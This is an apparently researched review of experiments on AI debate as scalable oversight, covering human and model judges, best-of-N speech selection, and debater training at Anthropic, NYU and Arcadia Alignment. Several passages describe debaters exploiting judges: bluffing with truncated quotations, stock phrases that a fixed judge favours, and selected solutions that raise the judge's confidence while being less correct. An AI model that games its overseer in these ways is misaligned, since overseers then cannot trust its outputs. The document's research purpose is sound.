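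Five experiments with 507 people tested several formats. Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. This is partly because more people started out wrong, but those people also switched at a higher rate, about 35% compared with 11% of those who started out right.

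People who spoke to a consultant changed their minds more often than those who read a debate, but they did not become more accurate. Of 80 people, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after a debate. A reward based on confidence would therefore have given the consultants high rewards for speeches that did not improve accuracy.

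Human judges' confidence after a debate was informative. In a larger group that also included people who would later discuss the debate with others, 61.3% of all judgments were correct, compared with 75% of those with a confidence of at least 85 (about 28% of the total).

The model judges gave mixed results:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
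| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of these models probably knew many of the facts already, so a debate could teach them little. To create judges with something to correct, the researchers wrote a true or false general belief about the subject into the model's instructions. One false belief was that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

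When GPT-5.2 was assigned a false belief, its accuracy fell from 16.7% before the debate to 5.6% after it, so the debate strengthened the error. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 13.1% to 8.1%, though that change could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, since some models do correct themselves. The researchers also acknowledge a weakness in their method. They told the judge to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a judge that kept its false belief may simply have been following the first instruction.

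The models' confidence often followed the belief they were assigned. The researchers measured how often a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. In panels of judges, mostly copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the value was 0.83 to 0.89 for judges with a true belief. For judges with a false belief it was 0.10 to 0.37, so they were usually more confident when they were wrong. Some models' confidence also barely changed. Under one method of inducing a true belief, Gemma's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 28.4% during the debate, while its average confidence rose from 93.8 to 94.3.

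### Panels of judges

Combining several judges' answers improved accuracy more for people than for models. When the researchers grouped people's answers into sets of three and took the majority, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident votes raised the accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Discussion among the people did not improve accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy went from 63.0% after the debate to 62.2% after the discussion, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

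For three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority voting raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8% and weighted voting raised it from 52.5% to 55.3%, but neither gain was statistically significant. The starting figures were near 50% because, by design, half of these panels had a majority with a false belief. Panels of seven did not do significantly better. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and adding votes cannot correct a mistake that most of the panel makes.

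Requiring the three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Judges in the minority often adopted the majority's view, even when the minority was right. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed models from different companies and assigned them different personal backgrounds. The experiment does not separate the effect of the different models from that of the backgrounds.

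### Reading a model judge partway through

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* did not measure judges' confidence between speeches, so it offers only indirect evidence about confidence at those points. Its results still suggest which errors would matter. A constant bias, such as always rating debater A ten points too high, would do little harm to a reward based on confidence gain, because subtracting one confidence reading from the next removes it. A judge whose confidence hardly moves is a bigger problem, because every speech earns almost no reward. A judge that grows more certain of its starting belief whatever it reads would reward debaters for defending that belief.

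A gain also combines the errors of two readings. If each reading has an independent error of about 5 points, the gain has an error of about 7 points, which could exceed the effect of an ordinary speech.

The order of the speeches can cause larger errors. With no assigned belief, Llama was right in 83.3% of debates when the argument for the correct statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma's figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Order had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4 in the corresponding test with assigned beliefs. When both debaters write at the same time, an experimenter can show the judge both orders and average the results. When they take turns, swapping the order cannot correct a confidence reading taken after the first speech, because only one debater has spoken by then.

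Interim confidence readings might improve if the judge were trained to predict the final confidence from an unfinished debate. They would need to do this to penalise a bluff before the opponent replies. Some of the NYU judge's training data already took this form. For some consultancy transcripts, Arnesen and colleagues showed the model only the first speech but used the judgment that a person had made after the third, because no earlier judgment was available. They argued that little was lost because extra rounds had not made judges more accurate in previous experiments. In the preliminary work, the group did the same with some debates. An experimenter would have to check the judge's calibration after each speech, and repeat the check as the debaters change, because debaters can learn to exploit a judge during long training.

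## Does choosing speeches by judge confidence make judges more accurate?

Before training a debater, researchers can test whether choosing speeches by judge confidence helps. They have a debater write several speeches, keep the one that leaves the judge most confident in its answer, and check whether the judge then gets more questions right. On the hidden-passage task, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. The link was weaker on other tasks, and much of the evidence doesn't separate the effect of selecting speeches from differences between the models.

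### How best-of-N selection works

In a debate where both sides write at the same time, best-of-N selection has four steps:

1. The debater writes N different speeches for its next turn.
2. A judge model reads each one and gives its confidence in the debater's answer.
3. The speech with the highest confidence enters the transcript, and the researchers discard the rest.
4. The opponent chooses its own speech in the same way, and the debate moves on to the next turn.

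Selection is an easy substitute for training because both make persuasive speeches more common. A single sampled speech has a 10% chance of being among the 10% of a debater's possible speeches that most convince the judge. With N samples, the chance that at least one is in this top 10% is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 34% for four samples and 81% for sixteen. Researchers can therefore select more strongly for persuasiveness by raising N.

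However, the debater does not learn from this selection. If it happens to write a speech that exploits a weakness in the judge, selection will keep that speech but will not make the debater more likely to use the same trick in the next debate, whereas training would.

Selection also requires less of the judge than training does, because only the order of the candidates matters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* gives an example in which GPT-4-Turbo's scores for two speeches about the same character correspond to confidences of 99.98% and 95.4%. Both numbers are probably too high, but selection still picks the better speech if the judge has ranked the two correctly.

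### Scoring a speech before the opponent replies

The judge has to score each candidate before the opponent has spoken in that round, so a bluff can mislead it, as with interim confidence.

In Radhakrishnan's 2023 experiments at Anthropic, the judge saw each candidate speech beside a one-line placeholder for the opposing speech, which asserted that the other answer was correct according to the passage. Radhakrishnan considered generating several speeches for each side and keeping the one that won most often, which would have been closer to real debate training, but found that the placeholder worked well enough.

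*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used almost the same method. The line "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong" replaced the opponent's current reply. GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, then chose the better answer, and the researchers used the log-probability it gave to the letter of the debater's answer, A or B, as the score. From the second round on, the transcript also contained the opponent's real speeches from earlier rounds.

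In 2024 the NYU group replaced the placeholder with simulated opposing speeches. The model wrote N candidate speeches for its own side and two speeches for the other side, and the judge read every pairing. The group used the simulated speeches only to test the candidates, and the real opponent wrote its own.

The table uses invented numbers to show how this can change the choice. The second simulated speech happens to quote in full a sentence that the first candidate cuts short.

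| Candidate | Confidence beside the placeholder | Beside simulated speech 1 | Beside simulated speech 2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated quotation | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Sound quotation | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Scoring with the simulated speeches favours the sound quotation, whereas scoring with the placeholder favours the truncated one because the placeholder contains no evidence against it. With 16 candidates, using simulated speeches takes 32 judge readings instead of 16, plus two extra speeches. The test is still imperfect because the simulated opponent writes without having seen the candidate, so it can expose a bluff only if it happens to choose the right passage.

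### Twenty debaters

In its main test of the idea, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* compared 20 debaters on the hidden-passage task. Seven were versions of GPT-4-Turbo, seven of Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of Claude 1.3. The versions differed in how they produced speeches, with some using a single sample and others the best of up to 32. Several used critique-and-refinement, in which a second model that has read the story writes criticisms of a draft, GPT-4-Turbo picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the speech.

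The debates had three rounds. The researchers limited each speech to 150 words because model judges tended to prefer longer arguments, even when these were worse. They also had the judge read each debate with the answers in both orders.

The debaters met in a Swiss tournament, which pairs players with similar records so that not everyone has to play everyone else. Each debater played four matches on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The researchers then fitted Elo ratings to the results. If two debaters have ratings E_1 and E_2, the first should win this share of debates:

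win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_2 − E_1)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore predicts a win rate of 64%.

Each debater also received one rating for its performance with correct answers, E_C, and another for its performance with incorrect ones, E_I. When a debater argues against a copy of itself, the formula gives the expected judge accuracy:

judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C)/400))

If selection raises both ratings by 50 points, judge accuracy stays the same because the gap between them does not change. A gap of about 200 points corresponds to a judge accuracy of 76%.

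In the tournament, debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and the gap was wider for debaters with higher overall ratings. Each debater then argued against itself on 400 different questions. Debaters' Elo ratings correlated strongly with the judge's accuracy in these debates.

They measured the overall benefit of debate with one of the strongest debaters, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection:

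| Judge | Question and answers only | After a debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

On the larger set of 400 questions, debate closed about 60% of the gap between a model judge that had no help and one that could read the story. The figures in the table are less precise. Those debates covered only 47 questions, which alone gives the model judge's 76% a standard error of about 6 points. The 60% baseline for people comes from a separate set of 24 questions, because nobody could judge the same question twice. All of these results are for models from early 2024, which much stronger models have since replaced.

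### How much of the gain came from selection?

The table compares debate with no debate, so it does not show how selection affected judge accuracy. The correlation with Elo does not isolate the effect of selection either, because the choice of language model affected persuasiveness more than anything else. GPT-4-Turbo may simply be better than GPT-3.5-Turbo at finding evidence in a story.

When Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo debaters used only best-of-N selection, judge accuracy still rose as the debaters became more persuasive. Selection worked better than critique-and-refinement for the same number of model calls. For GPT-4-Turbo, persuasiveness stopped rising beyond 16 samples, but the best-of-32 version also used a setting that made its speeches more varied, which may have hurt their quality.

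Selection seems to have helped partly by improving the evidence. Within each model family, debaters with best-of-N selection or critique-and-refinement used more verified quotations on average. Judge accuracy fell when GPT-4-Turbo debaters could argue but not quote, and rose well above the level for ordinary debates when they could only quote. The arguments around the quotations helped the debater with the wrong answer more than the debater with the right one.

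Better selection of evidence might also have prevented many of the remaining mistakes. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates. In 67% of those debates, the debater with the correct answer chose poor quotations, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. Longer debates did not solve this problem. The model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weaker ones became less accurate after that.

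The correct side's advantage may come partly from the models' reluctance to lie. Their developers had trained them to be honest, and debaters with the wrong answer sometimes conceded. A concession makes the judge's task easy, but it is little evidence of whether debate can expose a determined liar. The researchers adjusted their prompts to make concessions rarer and used the most tempting wrong answer, for which a debater can usually find some support in the story. They also advised other groups to use Elo instead of judge accuracy when developing debaters, because concessions inflate accuracy.

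### Judges that did not choose the speeches

GPT-4-Turbo might select speeches that appeal only to itself. To check this, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reran the tournament with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. Both were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo but still did better with stronger debaters, so the benefit did not depend on using the same model to select speeches and judge debates.

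The benefit was smaller in a second test, where the model selecting the speeches was different from the judge. The researchers used GPT-4-Base, which lacks the later training that turns a model into an assistant, to select speeches for a GPT-4-Turbo judge. Judge accuracy fell, and its link with debater skill weakened. However, GPT-4-Base was also a poor selector because it strongly favoured whichever answer came first. The researchers also reused the old Elo ratings without checking whether the new selector had changed the debaters' skill.

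Human judges are a more important test, since debate is meant to help people. People judged debates between two weaker debaters: Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 selection, rated 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, rated −60. They were less accurate with both than with GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, rated 141. But their results for the two weaker debaters were very similar despite the 139-point gap, so people and model judges evidently find different things persuasive.

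This comparison changes both the language model and the amount of selection. Earlier rounds of the human study used GPT-4 models with various settings, including one round with no selection at all, and judge accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92%. The questions and prompts also changed from round to round, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, the evidence that best-of-N selection itself makes people more accurate is weaker than the evidence that it makes model judges more accurate.

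### The dispute over the abstract

A reader objected in an online discussion that the paper's abstract overstated its result. The abstract said that debate consistently helped people and models answer questions, without limiting the claim to one data set and to debaters who knew more than otherwise similar judges. The reader also pointed to unsuccessful attempts on other tasks, and argued that the researchers had found a case where debate works well, which is weaker evidence than if they had chosen an interesting task in advance and debate had worked on it. A more natural test, in this view, would use physics questions and a weaker judge, and compare debate with letting that judge solve the problems alone.

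One of the researchers accepted much of this and promised to qualify the abstract, which now names the reading task. An appendix reports the unsuccessful attempts. When GPT-4 acted as both debater and judge, with no hidden text, debate did worse on nine of ten benchmarks than asking GPT-4 directly. GPT-4 debaters also failed to help a Claude 2 judge on a general-knowledge test.

The researcher did not consider these failures strong evidence against debate, because the team had spent only a few weeks on the attempts and had not trained any debaters. Judging also seemed to require a model at about the level of GPT-4. Even on the hidden-passage task, debate helped Claude 2.1 only slightly as a judge and had no clear benefit for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The researcher agreed that the link between Elo and judge accuracy needed testing on other data sets.

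### Other tasks

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran such a test in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Unlike the 2026 mathematics experiments, which Kenton also led, this study trained no debaters. It used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Three were extractive tasks, in which the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Five were closed tasks, which tested mathematics, logic and knowledge with no hidden text, and one combined text with images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

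On the extractive tasks, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate after a debate than when it answered alone. All of them were even more accurate when they could read the article. On the closed tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to learn from debaters that were copies of itself, and Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the arguments.

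In the study's main experiments, each debater wrote four speeches and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive. When the researchers used a single speech instead, judge accuracy did not fall substantially on any type of task. They called this a mildly negative sign for debate training, since choosing the best of several speeches (best-of-N) is supposed to approximate that training.

This form of selection did little, but the experiment leaves open whether the judge's own confidence would have done more. The selector had only four samples to choose from, and it picked the speech it thought was most persuasive, rather than using confidence in the answer. In many of the debates, it was also a stronger model than the judge, so it may have preferred different speeches than the judge would have.

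Kenton and colleagues also compared five debaters of different strength in one-round debates. Four were different language models, and the fifth was Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4 selection. On the extractive tasks, debaters with higher Elo ratings made the judge more accurate, as in the earlier tournament. On the closed tasks, Elo ratings and judge accuracy both varied less between debaters. The correct side often had an advantage, but that advantage grew with Elo only on the extractive tasks. A judge that can work out an answer for itself depends less on the debaters, so their skill has less effect.

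The NYU group found a similar pattern on the hidden-passage task with 16 debaters, which it created by running four models, one based on Llama 2 and three on Mixtral, at four values of N. Every debater met every other in one-round debates. Raising N increased the win rate at every value tested, and judge accuracy rose with debater skill. This relationship was statistically significant but noisy. It also combined the effects of selection with those of different models and training data, and one of the four models had already been trained on judge preferences. Speeches by models trained to argue without an opponent produced nearly the same trend when the judge read them side by side. Debaters can't answer each other in a single round, so the experiment could show little about the value of rebuttal.

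### Selecting the critic's speeches too

In 2026, the research organisation Arcadia Alignment dealt with the missing reply by generating replies to every candidate speech. In its debates, a proposer writes a solution to a problem, a critic attacks it, and in some versions the proposer responds. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles, and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged whether the solution was correct.

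The team used 28 problems from three collections: programming contests (LiveCodeBench), visual puzzles on coloured grids (ARC-AGI-1), and theorems to prove in the formal language Lean (miniF2F). It chose problems that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in at most 60% of attempts, to leave room for improvement. The selection has two layers:

1. The proposer writes 50 solutions, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each. If there is a rebuttal, the proposer writes 20 for each critique.
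2. The judge reads every complete exchange, and its token probabilities for "yes" and "no" give its confidence in the solution.
3. For each solution, the team calculates the average confidence that would result if the critic wrote m critiques and used the most damaging one.
4. It uses these averages as scores and calculates which solution the proposer would choose from n candidates.

The team can vary n and m without generating more text. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom in a pool of K, best-of-n selects it with probability (r/K)^n − ((r − 1)/K)^n. The best of 50 solutions has a 2% chance when n is 1 and 18% when n is 10. With rebuttals, however, each problem needs more than 52,000 speeches and costs about $500.

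Arcadia Alignment also measured a different outcome from the 2024 studies, namely proposer accuracy, which is how often the selected solution is correct. Selection can help even if the judge is wrong about many individual solutions, as long as it tends to give correct ones higher scores.

Without a critic, selecting speeches by the judge's confidence raised proposer accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles. On the programming problems, it made the judge more confident but the chosen solutions less accurate, a clear case of judge exploitation. Adding a critic prevented this and also improved accuracy on the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal further improved results on the programming problems and grid puzzles but worsened them on the Lean proofs.

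On the programming problems and puzzles, debate did better than proposers without a critic, even when the team let those proposers use as much text to think as the longest debates contained. More text alone therefore does not explain the gains there. On the Lean proofs, the extra thinking helped more than debate did.

### Did a stronger critic help?

In theory, a critic that chooses its best attack should help the judge reject wrong solutions. The invented example below shows how.

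| Solution | Confidence after three different critiques | Average | After the most damaging critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

The wrong solution has the higher average because most critiques miss its flaw. A critic that tries all three critiques and keeps the most damaging one exposes the flaw.

Arcadia Alignment found no significant overall gain in judge accuracy from selecting the critic's or the rebuttal's speeches. An ordinary critic (m = 1) did about as well as one that chose from ten critiques. The team regards the question as open. The experiments used few problems and a limited pool of speeches, so under stronger selection the result depends on a handful of critiques, and a small gain is hard to detect. The proposer may also have done so well against an ordinary critic that a better one had little to add.

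A follow-up analysis found another reason. Most of the benefit came from averaging each solution's score over many critiques, which happens even with an ordinary critic. Choosing the most damaging critique added little, except on the programming problems with a rebuttal. The average is a form of rollout-estimated confidence. This suggests that seeing more replies may matter more than seeing the harshest one, at least with this amount of selection.

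The effect also varied between problems. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger selection helped the critic find a numerical counterexample. On another, even the best critiques lacked one, and selection made the results worse because the critic could still choose the false objection that the judge found most convincing.

In one of the successful cases, the judge rejected a wrong solution because of a miscalculated counterexample, which shows that its confidence can depend only loosely on whether an argument is correct. The problem asks how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a branching network, and the proposer gave an incorrect formula. After a critique that wrongly accepted the formula for a centre with two neighbouring points, the judge's confidence in the solution was 0.59. It fell to 0 after the strongest critique, which put the answer for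 that case at 4, compared with 6 from the formula. The true answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first point, one to return, and an average of three more to reach the second.

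## Does training on judge confidence make judges more accurate?

Best-of-N selection picks a debater's most convincing speeches but leaves the debater unchanged. Researchers at Anthropic and New York University (NYU) instead trained debaters on the judge's confidence, using the hidden-passage task. In the NYU study, a fixed judge's accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points as the debaters improved. In Anthropic's earlier experiments, accuracy rose by a similar amount, but the judge was also being trained, and better debaters made little difference to the accuracy of any one version of it.

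### Anthropic: a judge that learns too

In 2023, Anthropic researchers first checked that best-of-N selection made debaters more persuasive, then trained a debater by reinforcement learning, and finally trained the debater and the judge together. They allowed one speech per side because in earlier internal attempts at longer debates, the models had failed to engage with their opponents and had lost coherence over several rounds. With a single speech, a debater could still answer the most obvious objections in advance.

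The final stage had five steps:

1. The debater, a version of Claude 2, reads the story and writes one speech for each of the two answers. Neither speech responds to the other.
2. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, reads the question, the answers and both speeches, and produces a logit for each answer.
3. Each speech earns the logit of its own answer minus the logit of the other answer. If the logits are 2.0 and 0.5, one speech earns +1.5 and the other −1.5.
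4. Reinforcement learning makes speeches with high rewards more likely. Both speeches come from the same model, so it learns from arguing both sides.
5. On some of the questions, the judge also learns to predict the correct answer from the debate.

When each debater gives only one speech, the judge's confidence after the speeches is also its final confidence. At first the researchers added a second reward from a preference model, which scores how much people would like a text. Further experiments using only the judge's logits as the reward gave similar results.

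The researchers trained on 1,586 questions and tested on 500 others. For comparison, they trained a blind judge on the same questions and correct answers but without any speeches.

| Training step of the judge | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy of the blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge did better than chance, presumably because some wrong answers sound unlikely even to someone who has not read the story. But training did not make it more accurate on new questions. The other judge's lead over it grew from about 6 points to about 11, so that judge must have become better at using the speeches.

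Each figure in the middle column is an average over many debaters, from different points in training and with different values of N. If all three judges read debates by the same debaters, only the judge changes from one row to the next, so differences between debaters can't explain this gain. The debaters may still have helped indirectly, because the judge learned from their speeches.

Training and best-of-N selection both made the debaters more persuasive, as measured by Elo ratings, and the two gains added up. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* reports that training raised the ratings by about 100 points, which corresponds to winning 64% of debates against the starting model. According to Bowman's slides, the system also became better at finding the truth, even as the dishonest debater became more effective. This fairly describes the debaters and judge together, but it does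 not show that better debaters make a given judge more accurate.

Anthropic tested this by plotting judge accuracy against the debaters' Elo rating, with a separate line for each version of the judge. The lines would slope upwards if better debaters made judges more accurate, but none showed a strong effect. The researchers thought the most likely reason was the models' limited ability, and they did not treat the result as strong evidence against debate.

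In debates between unequal opponents, a large difference in skill seriously reduced accuracy, since a strong debater could often win with the wrong answer. The judge at step 50 handled these mismatches better than earlier versions did. Training therefore made the judge somewhat harder for a skilled debater to mislead, although the problem remained.

### NYU: a judge that stays the same

Arnesen and colleagues used the version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had tuned on human judgments as the judge. They kept it fixed, so any change in its accuracy had to come from the speeches. The debater was Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, and its only advantage over the judge was access to the story. The original Llama-3-8B could read only about 8,000 tokens at once, and the stories exceed 10,000, so they used a version that the company GradientAI had adapted to longer texts.

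The researchers first trained the debater to imitate 2,574 speeches, 564 from human debaters and 2,010 from GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 selection. They mixed in 1,716 examples of ordinary instructions and responses to preserve its ability to follow instructions.

The researchers then trained the debater on the judge's confidence in two rounds, using the preference pairs from branching rollouts. They chose preference training over standard reinforcement learning because it was easier to implement and tune. The results compare versions of the debater from different points in the second round.

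The test set contained 433 questions. Some of the human debates in the training data used questions from the same source, so Arnesen and colleagues excluded every question from those debates and any other question about the same stories.

Training clearly improved the debater at its own objective. Based on their Elo ratings, the imitation model would win 31% of its debates against an average version of the debater, and the final model would win 67%. This gap of about 260 Elo points corresponds to an expected win rate of 82% for the final model against the imitation model. The final model won 82.5% of their actual debates.

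When each model debated a copy of itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the final model than with the imitation model. Average accuracy across all versions was 77%. The judge had never trained on speeches by these debaters.

Arnesen and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻⁶ for this gain, so chance alone would almost never produce one so large. They must have used more than one verdict per question from each model to calculate it. A 4-point gain on 433 questions is about 17 extra correct verdicts. Even if 17 verdicts had changed from incorrect to correct and none from correct to incorrect, the p-value would be about 10⁻⁵.

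Extra debates on the same questions make the estimate for those questions more precise, but they add no new stories. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own statistics, where attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. The NYU result is therefore strong evidence of a gain on these 433 questions, but somewhat weaker evidence of how large the gain would be on others.

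### How large is a gain of four points?

The NYU judge was still much less accurate than a model that could read the story. It averaged 77%, while GPT-4-Turbo got 92.5% of similar questions right in the earlier best-of-N experiments when it could read the whole story. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael describes the hope that a judge who has not read the story will do as well as an expert who has.

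Most of what the debaters learned also seems to have helped both sides about equally. If accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, which would fit the reported average and gain, then by the Elo formula for judge accuracy the correct side's lead grew by about 39 points, from about 191 to about 230. The debater's overall rating rose by about 260 points over the same training.

This comparison is rough because each win in the NYU tournament depends on two debates with the sides swapped, so small differences in skill produce larger differences in rating than in single debates. Still, the advantage of arguing for the truth probably grew much more slowly than the debaters' ability to persuade.

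The judge's accuracy rose with the debaters' skill on both easy and hard questions (p < 10⁻⁴ for each). Arnesen and colleagues classified the questions by asking the imitation model which answer it would rather defend. They counted the 66% of questions for which it chose the correct answer as easy, and the rest as hard. The judge was right on 82.5% of the easy questions and 65.7% of the hard ones.

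The debater would have chosen the wrong answer to every hard question, but a judge that could not read the story was right about two-thirds of the time. Arguing both sides apparently brought out evidence that the debater had not used when choosing an answer. Some of the judge's success may come from its own sense of which answer is more plausible, since the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, is more capable than the debater, and Anthropic's blind judge was right 67% of the time without any speeches.

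All of these figures are for a model judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the same kind of debate affected people and models differently, so a 4-point gain for a tuned GPT-4-Turbo may poorly predict how much a human judge would gain.

### Does a second speech help?

Irving and colleagues expected debate to work because each debater can point out the other's mistakes. In the NYU format, debaters can do this only in the second speech. Arnesen and colleagues used the same procedure to train separate debaters that speak only once, to find out what the second speech adds.

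The judge was as accurate after one speech from each side as after two. This is surprising, because a second speech gives each side room for a rebuttal and more quotations. Accuracy also rose with the skill of the one-speech debaters.

Another comparison suggests the same thing. The judge was right 77% of the time when it read debates, and 75% of the time when it read two speeches from each side, written without seeing the other side's. The models that wrote those separate speeches had also trained without an opponent, so even this small difference may have nothing to do with rebuttal.

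Arnesen and colleagues suggest that either the debaters fail to refute each other meaningfully or the judge gains nothing from reading the refutations. In their example about the travelling family, both second speeches begin by accusing the other debater of misinterpreting a character's words, in almost the same phrasing. A judge who cannot read the story learns little from two matching accusations, even if one of them is true.

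Debates between people have also had mixed results. Arnesen and colleagues describe two studies in which one- and two-turn debates did not help human judges who had limited time to look at the story. A later study with human debaters found that debate did help. Its judges could not see the story, but they could question the debaters and decide when to stop. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* gives their accuracy as 84%. The later study's researchers thought its longer, more interactive debates partly explained the success, so two fixed speeches from a small model may be a weak test of rebuttal.

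Elasky and colleagues reached a similar result with models that had no debate training. They removed the rebuttals from debates about programming and logic problems and found no measurable change in the judge's performance. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement about whether the proposed answer was right. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. They did not test whether rebuttals are useful during training.

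Kenton and colleagues compared training in which the critic has the last word with training in which the first debater can reply, and found that whether the reply helped depended on the judge. In preliminary experiments with their standard judge, it brought no advantage. They then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems by itself.

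With the weakened judge, adding a reply kept the judge's verdicts more reliable during training and made the debater's solutions nearly as accurate as with the standard judge and no reply. Kenton and colleagues had expected this, because a judge that cannot work out the answer has to rely more on the debate. The same reasoning may explain part of the NYU result, since GPT-4-Turbo is a far stronger model than Llama-3-8B and may have had little use for Llama's rebuttals.

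### Why did only one study find a trend?

The studies differ in so many ways that no single comparison between them can identify the cause.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | NYU, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Debater | Claude 2 | Llama-3-8B |
| Speeches per side | One | Two, or one in a separate experiment |
| Reward | Difference between the judge's logits | Judge's final confidence |
| Judge during training | Learns from correct answers | Fixed |
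| Test questions | 500 | 433 |
| Rise in debater Elo | About 100 | About 260 |
| Accuracy of a given judge as debaters improve | No strong trend | Up 4 points |

**The number of speeches** is the easiest explanation to rule out. The NYU debaters that spoke only once also made the judge more accurate as they improved, so the one-speech format alone cannot explain why Anthropic found no such trend.

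**The judge changed during training**, so the rise from 73.1% to 77.7% is weak evidence about the debaters. This change explains the flat trend less well, because Anthropic measured that trend separately for each version of the judge. Still, as the judge's preferences changed, the same speech would have earned a different reward, so the debaters may have used part of their training to adjust to the judge. But when Anthropic trained debaters against a fixed judge, they picked up stock phrases that it favored, and training the judge alongside them solved this problem.

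Calibration may also have played a part. The NYU judge was well calibrated before the debaters began training on it. Anthropic's reward used the logits of a judge that was still learning, and the logit scale gives heavy weight to extreme confidence. If the judge was overconfident, the debaters had a strong incentive to make already convincing speeches even more convincing, which does little for accuracy. Neither group trained the same debater against both a calibrated and an uncalibrated judge, so this explanation is a guess.

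**The debating model's strength** could matter in either direction. Anthropic's researchers suspected that models in 2023 were too weak for the trend to appear. The NYU result counts against this, because the trend appeared with a small open model. A weak debater may even make the trend easier to see. A small model that had learned only by imitation probably had plenty of room to improve, and using the story better would have made its speeches both more persuasive and more informative. Claude 2 may already have been past that stage. Arnesen and colleagues note that the earlier best-of-N experiments also showed no clear link between skill and accuracy among the strongest debaters, those at the level of GPT-4.

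The simplest explanation is low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Anthropic's training raised the debater's rating by about 100 points, compared with 260 for the NYU debater. By the rough estimate above, the correct side's lead grew by 39 points as the NYU debater improved. At the same ratio, a 100-point gain would widen the lead by 15 points and raise accuracy from 75% to about 76.6%. That increase is smaller than the standard error, which is about 2 percentage points for an accuracy near 75% on 500 questions.

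The two studies' Elo ratings are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different judges and rules for winning. Even so, the calculation shows that Anthropic could easily have missed an effect of the size that NYU found. The two results may not conflict, since Anthropic's flat trend rules out a large benefit from better debaters and the NYU study found a small one.

### Can a fixed judge survive longer training?

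The NYU study trained its debater for only two rounds. A debater trained for longer against a fixed judge has more time to find the judge's weaknesses, so an early gain could disappear later. Kenton and colleagues provide some evidence on this from mathematics problems, where they kept the judge fixed through many steps of reinforcement learning.

The researchers measured how well the judge told correct solutions from incorrect ones with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). The MCC is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. Accuracy can mislead because the model solves more problems as it trains. Once 75% of its solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 75% accurate, even though it cannot tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

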